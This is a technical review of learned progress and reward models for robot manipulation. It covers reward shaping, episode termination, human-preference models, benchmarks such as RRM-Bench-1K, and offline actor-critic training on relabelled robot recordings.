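The threshold is the chance of success that the held score would imply if it were a true value. If a drop is worth 0.2 and a stack 0.9, a held block that becomes a stack with probability $p$ has a value of $0.2 + 0.7p$. A held score of 0.7 therefore implies a 71% chance, and an arm that succeeds only 60% of the time earns more reward by holding the block than by trying to stack it. This can happen because the ranking loss doesn't tie the score to the arm's actual chance of success.

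In most manipulation tasks, a drop is less serious than this, because the arm can pick the block up again. Suppose 150 steps remain, the held score is 0.7, and recovering a dropped block takes 30 steps. If the policy's reward at each step is the score itself, success gains $0.2 \times 150 = 30$ and a drop loses $0.5 \times 30 = 15$, so an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in three. With 30 steps left, the threshold is back at 71%. If the reward is instead the undiscounted change in score, a drop that the policy recovers from doesn't reduce the total.

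### Discounted changes

Many algorithms discount future rewards, and this turns a reward for changes back into a reward for levels. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, point this out. For an episode that never ends, the discounted sum of plain changes is

$$\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^{t}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

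The right-hand side is a constant plus a discounted sum of progress levels. Tan and colleagues conclude that such a reward favours safe stagnation over a risky attempt to finish. A finished task still has the highest score, so the policy should finish if it can do so reliably. The choice between holding and stacking returns, along with its threshold.

Their remedy is to add shaping, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, to a success reward. On three real tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with this shaping and 41.3% without it. In the unshaped runs, the robot reached "good-enough" states and stayed there. In simulation, the shaped policy succeeded about as often as one trained on success alone (81.0% against 79.9%), but it needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to reach most of its final success rate. The theory predicts this, since shaping should change how fast a policy learns but not what it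 finally does. On eight real tasks the gap was much larger, 95.2% against 68.0%, but that comparison used a different learning algorithm.

The guarantee covers only the shaping term. Tan and colleagues give the success reward whenever predicted progress reaches 0.95. If the progress model scores a near miss that high, the policy is rewarded as if it had finished the task, which changes the goal. The green band in the 2019 sketches could be used to give the success reward in the same way, with the same risk.

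### Objections to strict shaping

*Beyond Pixels* (2026) criticizes potential-based shaping because an attempt that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets nearly the same total reward as one that never grasps it. These totals are right if only the final result matters, but they do little to reinforce the useful steps before the drop. The paper adds a potential that grows each time the robot reaches a milestone.

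In practice, however, most successful reinforcement learning on robots has used direct shaping rewards, which have no such guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid.

*Tev* (2026), which deals with software agents, deliberately gives up the guarantee so that partial progress counts, but still scores any attempt that passes above any that fails. This makes sense where a half-finished job is useful. For a robot, clearing four cups out of five is useful, but holding a block in the air is not.

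### When the episode ends

In the 2019 setup, only a safety stop ended an episode early. An arm that stacked the blocks early could keep receiving a reward of 0.9 at every remaining step, which favored policies that finished quickly.

If the episode ends at success, that reason disappears. Finishing the stack gives a reward of 0.9 once, while holding the block at 0.7 per step gives 1.4 over two steps and 70 over a hundred. The policy with the highest total reward holds the block until the last moment and then stacks it.

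A per-step penalty corrects this if it is larger than the score for holding the block. With a penalty of 1, holding for 100 steps gives a total of $100 \times (0.7 - 1) = -30$, while stacking at once gives $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$. But the penalty also makes other ways of ending the episode attractive. An arm that has dropped a block and scores 0.2 loses 0.8 per step, or 80 over 100 steps. It could avoid most of that loss by triggering a safety stop, so the stop needs its own penalty.

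Another solution is to reward each achievement only once. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a ladder-climbing humanoid has to replace a light bulb. Because the bulb stays in its socket once seated, rewarding the robot for it at every step would encourage it to wait until time ran out. The benchmark therefore rewards changes in progress and adds a single bonus for completion.

There are still good reasons to end episodes at success. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) do so in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* because otherwise much of the recorded data would show a robot sitting idle after finishing the task.

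### Do people judge reward or regret?

The confusion between reward and value also affects pairwise comparisons. Christiano and colleagues modelled people as preferring the clip with more total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people also consider the situations in which a clip begins and ends. They compare a clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall with one in which a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within either clip, so the first clip has more total reward, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

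They propose that preferences follow regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. For a clip $\sigma$ in a task without chance events,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^{*}(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_{t \in \sigma} r_t + V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\right],$$

where $V^{*}$ is the value under an optimal policy. The car heading for the wall ends in a state with a very low value, so its regret is high.

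To test this, the researchers recruited people online to compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost one or two depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. People learned the rules, drove the van themselves and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

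The regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing (average prediction losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). This modest advantage carried over to the learned behaviour. With roughly 18 to 90 judgements, reward functions learned by assuming regret led to near-optimal driving more often, while with 181 or more, both kinds always did. The researchers had chosen some of the clip pairs to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than driving at random.

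The regret model assumes that people recognise good behaviour, which is easier on a map with known rewards than in a video of a crumpled cloth.

Knox and colleagues also show how comparisons can go wrong when episodes vary in length. Predictions depend only on the difference between two clips' total rewards, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes no prediction for clips of equal length. But if the reward is −1 for each step until the van reaches its goal, adding 2 makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Scores learned from sketches are all positive, so a policy trained on them has a reason to prolong the episode.

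### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes summed reward, the network learns something other than a reward function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, identify it as the optimal advantage,

$$A^{*}(s,a) = Q^{*}(s,a) - V^{*}(s),$$

where $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. The advantage is zero for the best action in any state and negative for every other.

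Using an exact advantage as the reward does no harm, because the best total from any state is zero and only optimal actions achieve it. The exact advantage is the original reward shaped with $V^{*}$ as the potential, so the policy can learn quickly. This may explain why methods that assume people judge by summed reward work well even though people don't seem to judge that way.

A learned advantage contains errors, however, so the best action in a state may score slightly above or below zero. If the robot can return to an earlier state with a net gain in reward, an optimal policy will repeat that loop forever. If every loop loses reward, an optimal policy will end the episode if it can, even in tasks where the robot should keep going.

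Knox and colleagues tested this prediction on 90 small grid tasks with simulated preferences based on regret. They compared policies optimized with the learned function as a reward against policies that took the action the function scored highest. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the prediction based on loops was correct about which would do better. In the other two runs, both policies were close to optimal.

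Including the steps after an episode ends in the comparisons, each with zero reward, brings the scores of the best actions closer to zero. The researchers recommend this but warn that an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode often remains.

One reply is that summed reward is simpler, because learning a reward function from regret requires the optimal values for that function, which change with every update. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accepts the evidence for regret but still describes the summed-reward model as appealing, both for its simplicity and because so much research builds on it. Knox and colleagues themselves suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

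None of these experiments used sketches, but they are related. If a sketched curve were the optimal value and only finishing the task earned reward, then, ignoring discounting and chance, the change in the curve at each step before success would be the advantage.

### Treating progress as a value from the start

Some recent systems train a model to predict a value directly. Ghasemipour and colleagues' model predicts $d(s)$, the number of steps the robot still needs to reach its goal. If each step until then had a reward of −1, $-d(s)$ would be the undiscounted value under the policy that produced the training data, usually a person steering the robot. The reward used to train the new policy is the reduction in predicted steps from one state to the next, $d(s) - d(s')$, and the episode ends when $d$ is close to zero.

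With $V = -d$, this reward splits into two parts:

$$V(s') - V(s) = (1-\gamma)V(s') + \left[\gamma V(s') - V(s)\right].$$

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping. The first part is a small reward for the level of $V$, which also steers the robot towards situations that the human operators handled well. Because $V$ is negative until the robot reaches its goal, this part penalizes each step, and the robot never gets a positive reward for hovering near the goal. On a simple block-pushing robot, the method raised success from 45% to 75% with 10% more robot time, whereas eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

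A value can also differ from the progress curve a person would draw. In one recording, a robot has grasped a peg at an angle that makes insertion impossible, and the predicted number of remaining steps stays high. When the robot drops the peg, the prediction falls because the robot can now pick it up properly. An annotator sketching progress might well lower the curve then.

Liang and colleagues' survey of reward models separates progress from value for this reason. A robot that loses something it had achieved has lost progress, but its expected return can remain high if it is likely to recover. Value also depends on the policy. *RECAP*, the training method behind the robot policy π*0.6, fits a value function to the returns in its recorded data and uses it to judge which actions did better than expected. Its values describe the policies that collected those data, so they go out of date as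 the robot improves, whereas a block halfway to the stack represents the same progress under any policy.

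## Testing a learned reward before training on it

However researchers turn progress into reward, the policy will learn from the reward model's mistakes. Training a policy is a slow way to find these mistakes, whereas testing the reward model on recorded attempts takes only labels and computing time. Cabi and colleagues repeated their rounds of sketching and training until the reward predictions were "satisfactory", so they tested the reward partly by training on it. A good policy also doesn't prove that the reward is accurate because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a reward can be useful to a policy without estimating progress faithfully.

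### What the usual tests measure

Suppose a robot reaches the green block, lifts it, drops it, picks it up again and holds it over the red block, then stacks it. An annotator sketches its progress at these five moments as 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. One reward model reproduces the sketch exactly. Another ignores the video and outputs the fraction of the episode that has elapsed.

Ranking accuracy on held-out sketches is the share of pairs of moments that a model puts in the right order. Five moments form ten pairs. The first model orders all ten correctly. The clock orders eight correctly, because it ranks the drop above the two moments before it. In a demonstration without setbacks, the clock would order every pair correctly.

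Accuracy also depends on how far apart in time the two frames are. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing progress models on eight simulated kitchen tasks. The models averaged 73% accuracy when the frames were more than seven seconds apart and 56% when they were one to five seconds apart. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

Value-order correlation (VOC) measures how closely a model's scores follow the order of the frames in time. In its usual form it is a rank correlation,

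$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its rank by time, and $n$ is the number of frames. The clock scores 1. The model that matches the sketch ranks the five moments 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the correlation is $1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. The better model gets the lower mark because it noticed the drop. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, make the same objection. They compare predictions with labels that fall during mistakes instead of with time.

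Other tests use only the end of an attempt. In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) average a model's scores over the last 2% of each attempt, then count how often a success scores higher than a failure at the same task. If the attempts also include partial successes, $\tau_a$ measures how well the final scores rank the attempts. This is the Kendall's tau that can compare two sketches, except that tied pairs count in the denominator. The clock ends every attempt at 1, so all pairs are tied and its $\tau_a$ is 0.

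A test for setbacks checks whether the model correctly predicts a fall in progress from one moment to the next. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted falls that really happened, and recall $R$ is the share of real falls that the model predicted. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is high only if both are high.

### RRM-Bench-1K

In ordinary recordings, progress usually comes with movement, elapsed time and a finished-looking scene. Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, for their November 2026 survey to separate progress from these cues. It has 1,117 videos of five kinds of real robot carrying out 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Many of the videos repeat an attempt, either filmed from another camera or judged against a narrower instruction, and the paper's counts imply fewer than 220 separate attempts.

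Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a score over time. Four contrast suites contain the difficult cases:

- Motion without effect, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that does not flip.
- The wrong object or place. For example, the robot grasps and releases a product properly but puts it in the wrong basket.
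- An achievement that is later lost. In one video, the robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over.
- A hidden view. In one attempt, the wrist camera faces the front of a drawer while the robot puts a bottle opener inside.

The survey tested 27 evaluators, including seven general-purpose vision-language models, and compared them with a control based only on elapsed time. For the results in the table, the general-purpose models scored each video as a sequence of frames, one per second. Flora-Rewarder and VLAC-Cut are specialised reward models that were trained partly on failed or flawed attempts.

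| Evaluator | Correlation with time (VOC) | Ranking of outcomes ($\tau_a$) | Detection of falls (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 0.891 | 0.601 | 0.305 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
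| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| ProcVLM | 0.382 | 0.175 | 0.201 |
| Large Reward Models (progress) | 0.198 | 0.157 | 0.136 |

The clock scores higher than every model on the first measure but fails completely on the other two. GPT-6.1 Sol does best on those two, yet it detected only 24% of the falls, and about three quarters of the falls it predicted were real. When it saw just two neighbouring frames at a time, it detected 36% of the falls, but only a third of its predictions were real. The way one asks the question therefore matters about as much as the choice of model.

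Accuracy would be misleading here because the reference score rose in 90.2% of the one-second steps in which it changed. A program that always answers "rising" would therefore be 90.2% accurate, and no evaluator did better than 86.5%. To counter this, the survey averages the F1 scores for rises and falls. Always answering "rising" then scores only 0.474, but this still beats half of the specialised models tested with a single camera.

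### Why good final scores coexist with poor moment-to-moment scores

The same models were much better at judging finished attempts. On 28 tasks where attempts differed in how much they achieved, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete attempt its highest final score 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Liang and colleagues also selected the tenth of attempts that each model scored highest at the end. The task was completed in 100% of the attempts selected using Robometer, 93% using RoboReward and 87% using GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 47% for a random selection.

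To choose among finished attempts, a model only has to rank them, and their final scenes often differ visibly. It can therefore choose well even if it misjudges everything in the middle of each attempt. Detecting a setback is harder because the model must compare scenes a second apart, when little may have changed. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse for this, and its output stayed the same in 73% of the one-second comparisons. It still filtered attempts well because it usually grades a completed task higher than an incomplete one.

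The result for RoboReward also depends on the scoring rule. In Liu and colleagues' test, RoboReward ranked the success above the failure in only 28% of pairs. Ties counted as errors, and a scale with only five grades produces many ties, which probably explains part of the difference.

Training labels are another likely cause. If a model learned mostly from successful demonstrations labelled by elapsed time, activity and progress rose together in its training data. The survey looked at 131 attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the state of the task in most of these attempts. However, the median difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05.

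The benchmark's rules account for some of the missed falls. Of its 1,702 falls, 863 mark the end of a failed try. The program adds provisional credit during a try and removes it if the try fails. If a model never added that credit, it has none to remove, but the benchmark still counts its unchanged score as a miss. The low figures for detecting falls therefore overstate the problem somewhat.

Detection rates depended on what caused the fall in progress. General-purpose models that scored whole videos detected between 12% and 39% of the 704 falls that followed a drop or a failed release, but only 0% to 6% of the 54 that followed the robot putting something in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback in any task, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. Robometer did better on wrong placements, but no specialised model detected more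 than half of them.

Some models in the survey also scored failed attempts as highly as completed ones. Flora-Rewarder scored 3% of the 34 failures in the first two suites at least as high as the median completed attempt. The share was 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model at detecting falls from a single camera.

Robometer detected 55% of the falls in which the robot lost something it had achieved, and RoboReward detected none. These percentages could change a lot with more data, because there are only 66 such falls, from seven attempts.

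Hiding the decisive view lowered the scores of 24 of the 26 evaluators. For the attempt with the bottle opener, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress in 55% to 99% of comparisons between two frames. The prompt allowed only the answers "closer" and "further", so these rates partly reflect the prompt. When the same models scored these videos as a whole, their scores stayed nearly constant. None of the tested setups let a model answer that it could not see enough.

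### Testing recovery from errors

A simple way to test whether a learned reward detects setbacks is to play a successful recording forwards and then backwards. The score should rise and then fall. Liu and colleagues include this test in a benchmark of 35 two-armed tasks, 20 of them on real robots, with 2,792 test recordings. The larger version of TOPReward, which uses a vision-language model's probability that the task is complete, had a correlation with time of 0.94 on ordinary recordings, but only 0.25 when averaged over the forward and backward halves. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.99 and 0.96 on the same two measures.

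A model can pass this test and still miss real drops. Robometer scored 0.89 on the forward and backward halves but detected only 26% of the falls in RRM-Bench-1K. It was trained on rewound videos, which look much more like the backward halves than like a block slipping from a gripper.

For a more realistic test, human operators made the robots fail in the same way and then either carry on without correcting the error, correct it, or try to correct it and fail. The model's score should fall at the initial error in all three cases. If the robot carries on without correcting the error, the score should not rise overall while the error continues. If the robot tries to correct it, the score should rise during the attempt, then keep rising if the correction works or fall if it does not.

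A model passes a recording only if its score moves in the right direction at every stage. Guessing each direction by coin flip would pass one in four recordings of the first kind and one in eight of the others, or about 17% on average. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33%. The best result was 39%, from a preview of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 that had been given one demonstration of each task. Several models raised their scores during the correction but did not lower them when the correction failed.

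The test requires the learned reward to rise even during a correction that eventually fails, which is debatable. A person sketching progress might keep the curve flat until the block was back in the gripper. A low pass rate can therefore result from a different idea of progress as well as from poor perception.

Wang and colleagues show why a test set needs enough mistakes. Their dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 recordings of handling parcels and of scanning and storing medicine bottles, with labels for the frames that show errors such as drops and empty grasps. They trained a network that predicts a probability for each level of progress, and compared two ways of reducing these probabilities to one number. The simpler way takes the median, while the other picks the likely level closest to the previous estimate.

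| Test set | Recordings with a mistake | Average error, median | Average error, level closest to the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1 of 196 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Medicine bottles | 25 of 120 | 0.060 | 0.033 |

The median was very slightly better on parcels, so a researcher with only that test would have chosen it, but its error on bottles was nearly twice as large. ReSTEP can't test whether a model recognises final failure, because all of its recordings end in success.

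### What human evaluators reject

These benchmarks mostly test whether the robot achieved something, but people also care how. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with human evaluators on RoboArena, a collection of real-robot trials from many sites. The comparison covered 723 tasks, each with two to six attempts that evaluators had scored from 0 to 100. The models were ReWiND, which learned from successful demonstrations and altered copies of them; GVL, which prompted GPT-5 to score frames in shuffled order; and Robo-Dopamine.

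One test adds up each reward model's scores over an attempt and checks whether the totals rank pairs of attempts as human evaluators did. Guessing would match the evaluators on 50% of pairs. The models matched them on 72% to 77% for picking up and placing objects, in the low or mid 60s for pouring and for reorienting objects, and on 52% to 62% for using tools.

The models' typical mistake was to reward behaviour that resembled success. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and put it on the table but knocked it into a bowl, despite an instruction to avoid the bowl. All three models gave high rewards. In another, GVL and ReWiND raised their scores while the robot spilled nuts outside the plate.

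Some of the disagreement may come from adding up the scores. A slow failure that stays around 0.6 can have a higher total than a quick success if the recording of the success ends early. This makes the comparison a less precise test of the models' perception, but it is still relevant to training, because a policy rewarded with the progress level at every step is trained on such totals.

Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of "bad" data. Robotics groups tend to discard recordings of failures because they are of little use for imitation learning. Tian and colleagues urge companies and laboratories to release these recordings, with human judgements of what went wrong, and to generate more in simulation.

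They tested this remedy on a small scale, adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt without retraining any model. Written descriptions alone made no significant difference. Descriptions with videos improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as placing and pushing, but not on the hardest tasks, pouring and using tools. Agreement on those improved, by about 10%, only with moment-by-moment reward labels for a failed attempt. To get these labels, the researchers had GVL score pairs of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as a person had. The failure examples matched the tasks in the test, so the gains may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The two hardest categories also had only 30 and 47 tasks.

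Sudhakar and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they did retrain a model. They ran policies repeatedly from the same starting positions to get matching successes and failures, then trained a vision-language model to say which of two frames showed more progress. Removing the failures from the training data lowered the model's accuracy by 26% on pairs of a success and a failure. On eight real-robot tasks, the model trained with failures averaged 90%, compared with 55% for Gemini 3 without such training.

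One objection to collecting more failures is that cameras don't record force or touch, so the model may lack information it needs. Tian and colleagues reply that people recognised the bad behaviour without that information. In response to the proposal that models report their uncertainty, they say it is hard to measure how often a model wrongly rewards failures if it has only been given examples of success.

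### Labels that can fall

A sketch of a failed or clumsy attempt supplies much of what these datasets lack, because the curve can fall when the robot loses ground. A label based on elapsed time cannot. *UR-VC* (2026) points out a further consequence for training on changes in progress. With the label $t/T$, the change over $H$ steps is

$$\frac{t+H}{T} - \frac{t}{T} = \frac{H}{T},$$

which is the same for every action in the recording. A firm grasp and a drop get equal credit. The paper's correction compares similar-looking states across many recordings and combines their time labels, which requires no human annotation.

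No published study appears to compare hand-drawn sketches directly with elapsed-time labels. The closest comparison comes from Cao and colleagues, who retrained Robometer on long assembly tasks, once with its original progress target and once with labels that can decrease, built from annotators' marks of subtask ends and setbacks. On the paper's two measures of consistency, the new labels raised scores from 63.9 to 83.8 and from 59.7 to 70.2 for a model aeroplane, and from 76.0 to 87.0 and from 49.3 to 84.9 for a model car. This supports using labels that can decrease, but it doesn't test drawing them by hand, and the same group designed both the labels and the measures.

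The rules for assigning such labels differ. If the robot drops a screw, Cao and colleagues' label immediately removes all progress on that subtask, while Wang and colleagues' label declines gradually, no faster than it had been rising. A model trained on one kind of label would show errors when tested against the other, even if it recognised every drop. When sketching, the annotator decides how far to lower the curve for each drop.

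The 2019 ranking loss ignores sketched differences of 0.2 or less, so the reward model may not learn from a setback drawn as a small drop. Annotators should draw important setbacks as drops of more than 0.2, and the held-out test should report results for pairs of frames around setbacks separately.

### A checklist matched to the use

Liang and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be more accurate the harder a system optimises against it. Filtering recordings requires the least accuracy, and training a policy requires the most.

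To filter data:

- Rank finished attempts at the same task, including partial successes. Report $\tau_a$ and the share of the top tenth that completed the task, next to the share in a random selection.
- Include failures that resemble success, with wrong objects, wrong places and actions without effect. Count how many score as high as the median completed attempt.
- Repeat the test for each camera view that the filter will use.

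To stop the robot when something goes wrong:

- Give the model only the frames available at that moment. Some models, including Grana, can use later frames when they score a recording.
- Report the share of errors detected for each cause, and include stalls. Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, flag a failure when predicted progress either falls or stagnates.
- Count false alarms per faultless attempt. With pairs of frames, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly predicted a fall in 8% of the one-second steps where the robot made progress. Over 14 such steps, if the errors were independent, $1 - 0.92^{14}$, or 69%, of faultless attempts would have at least one false alarm. A single predicted fall is therefore too little reason to stop.
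- Measure the delay. In Liu and colleagues' test, the best model without a demonstration misplaced the start of an error by 25% of the recording on average, which would be five seconds in a 20-second attempt.

To train a policy:

- Run all of the tests above on attempts by recent policies as well as on demonstrations, and repeat them whenever the policy changes. Some failures appear only once a policy has optimised against the reward.
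- Find recordings in which the robot loses something and regains it. *Event2Reward* labels such cases with a simple rule that also works as a test: the score after the loss must be lower than both the score before it and the score after the recovery.
- Check the model's order of frames from different failed attempts against people's judgements.
- Convert the scores into rewards exactly as training will, add them up over each recorded attempt, and check that the attempts people prefer have the higher totals. Include attempts that hover just short of the goal.
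- Put the clock and the "always rising" answer through every test, and reject any test that they pass.

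## Training a policy on relabelled experience

Cabi and colleagues could use a trained reward model to score everything their robot had recorded. These recordings, kept in NeverEnding Storage, included more than 400 hours of video, sensor readings and actions. The team trained policies on two parts of this data, one with soft objects and one with coloured blocks.

| What the arm was doing (block dataset) | Episodes | Hours |
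|---|---|---|
| Following a person's controls, for all or part of the episode | 6,200 | 31.9 |
| Lifting the green block | 8,500 | 41.3 |
| Stacking green on red | 10,300 | 56.1 |
| Moving at random, by script | 13,100 | 70.9 |
| Whole dataset | 37,900 | 193.3 |

Some rows overlap, and the total includes episodes from other tasks. Only about 600 episodes are complete human demonstrations of lifting or stacking. In most of the other episodes with human control, a person temporarily took over from a policy.

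The researchers can search the store by date, policy, label or sketch. For each task, the reward network scores all 7 million steps of the block dataset.

### Batches, actor and critic

The algorithm trains on small random batches of recorded steps. If a new task has 100 demonstrations among 37,900 episodes, only 0.26% of a random batch would show that task. Cabi and colleagues therefore draw 25% of each batch from the task's own episodes and 75% from the whole store. In this example, this would use each demonstration about 95 times as often as plain random sampling.

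Cabi and colleagues use an actor-critic method, which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy $\pi$. The critic $Q(x,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and following the policy afterwards. For a recorded step with reward $r$ and next situation $x'$, training moves the critic's estimate towards

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(x', \pi(x')).$$

The critic uses its estimate for the next situation in place of everything that happens later, so the algorithm can combine parts of different episodes. Suppose that in one recording the arm lifts the block and drops it, and in another a person takes over with the block already in the gripper and stacks it. The critic learns from the second recording that holding the block can lead to a stack, which raises its estimate for the lift in the first.

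The actor learns from the critic alone. For each recorded situation, the algorithm calculates how the critic's estimate would change if the action were slightly different, and adjusts the policy in the direction that raises it:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\nabla_a Q(x,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(x)}\, \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(x)\right],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters. This needs no new robot time, but nothing in the stored data checks the critic's estimate for an action that the robot never tried.

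The algorithm closely follows D4PG, a method whose critic predicts a whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. For example, suppose an arm holds a block with 100 steps left, and a finished stack scores 0.9 per step while a dropped block scores 0.2. Without discounting, the return is about 90 for a success and 20 for a failure. If both are equally likely, an ordinary critic learns the average, 55, which never occurs, while a distributional critic learns that 20 and 90 are equally likely. The actor still uses the average of this distribution, so any benefit has to come from a better-trained critic. Cabi and colleagues chose the method partly because it had worked well for offline training on Atari games.

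Both networks can use information from earlier frames, unlike the reward network. Their inputs are two camera images, or three for the cloth task, and the arm's sensor readings. Each policy was trained for 400,000 updates, without first imitating demonstrations and without any special correction for offline data.

Three successive stacking policies used about 82%, 94% and 100% of the data that the researchers eventually collected. In the episodes they show, the first policy picks up the green block and drops it, the second tries to stack it, and the third succeeds. Each policy trained offline, but the researchers kept adding earlier policies' stacking attempts to the data. The 60% success rate for stacking therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on data without any stacking attempts by learned policies.

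### Results on the real arm

For lifting and stacking, the researchers tested each policy under three conditions, with ten starting positions in each. The normal condition used rectangular green blocks that were common in the training data and large red objects near the centre. The hard condition used more varied objects, with smaller red ones in varied places. The unseen condition used green objects that did not appear in training. A human operator judged whether each attempt succeeded.

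| Task | Normal | Hard | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the green object | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Stack green on red | 60% | 40% | 40% |

These percentages are uncertain because the samples are small. All of them are multiples of ten, which fits one trial per starting position. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible success rates for a sample of $n$ trials with an observed rate of $\hat p$:

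$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence}.$$

For eight successes in ten, $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 10$, and the interval runs from 49% to 94%. For six in ten, it runs from 31% to 83%. Cabi and colleagues compare their results with an earlier system that lifted blocks in 64% of trials and stacked them in 35%, and they note that the hardware differed. Each earlier rate lies inside the corresponding interval, so the comparison doesn't show that the new policies were better.

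In a larger test of 50 trials from random starting arrangements, the cloth-lifting policy succeeded 74% of the time, with an interval of 60% to 84%.

### What the ablations show

Cabi and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the method removed but kept the reward function the same. The last column gives the total successes over both tasks and all three conditions, assuming one trial per starting position.

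| Training | Lifting (normal, hard, unseen) | Stacking (normal, hard, unseen) | Successes in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80%, 80%, 50% | 60%, 40%, 40% | 35 |
| Without the random-motion episodes | 80%, 70%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 30% | 28 |
| Only episodes of the task itself | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 10%, 0% | 1 |
| Critic that predicts only the average | 30%, 20%, 10% | 20%, 0%, 0% | 8 |

When trained only on the task's own episodes, the policy succeeded in just one trial, although those episodes were the most relevant. With the same reward function but different stored data, it succeeded in 35. This algorithm therefore needs suitable data as well as a good reward function.

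Cabi and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of diversity in the data. Other researchers had found that standard algorithms fail offline when the data come only from experts or from the history of a single agent. This is consistent with how the actor learns. If the recordings show only a few actions in each situation, the critic has to estimate the values of the others without data, and the actor learns to choose actions whose values are overestimated. Recordings from other tasks show the results of many more actions.

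However, these policies had less data as well as less variety, since the lifting episodes make up only 22% of the block dataset and the stacking episodes 27%. A fairer test would compare the task's own episodes with an equal number drawn from many tasks.

The random-motion episodes mattered less. Removing them, about a third of the dataset, reduced total successes from 35 to 28, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest gap was in lifting unseen objects, where successes fell from five to two. If those seven successes had fallen at random among the 20 trials, the full method would have got at least five of them 17% of the time. The distributional critic made a much clearer difference.

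These results support relabelling more directly than they support sketching. The policies depended on recordings from other tasks, which would have had no suitable rewards without a reward model for the new task. But Cabi and colleagues did not report training on the same store of recordings with rewards from another source, such as success labels.

Konyushkova and colleagues came closer to such a test in simulation. Instead of using a reward model, they gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every other frame a reward of 0. The resulting policy did worse than plain imitation on two of four tasks.

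### Learning the reward and the policy together

In the USB experiment, the reward model and the policy both kept learning while the arm practised and a person added new sketches to the reward model's training data. With 100 sketched demonstrations and about 65 later sketches, the policy's average success rate over three repetitions passed 80% within eight hours.

At the sketching speed assumed earlier, the 165 or so sketches would take one or two hours to draw. Each attempt lasted only 15 seconds and started from a small region, with the gripper turned by at most 8.6 degrees in each direction. The policy saw only small images from the wrist camera, and a safety controller limited the force on the plug. An attempt ended if the arm reached the edge of its workspace. Every predicted reward was positive, so the policy was discouraged from going there because it would lose the reward it could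 still have earned.

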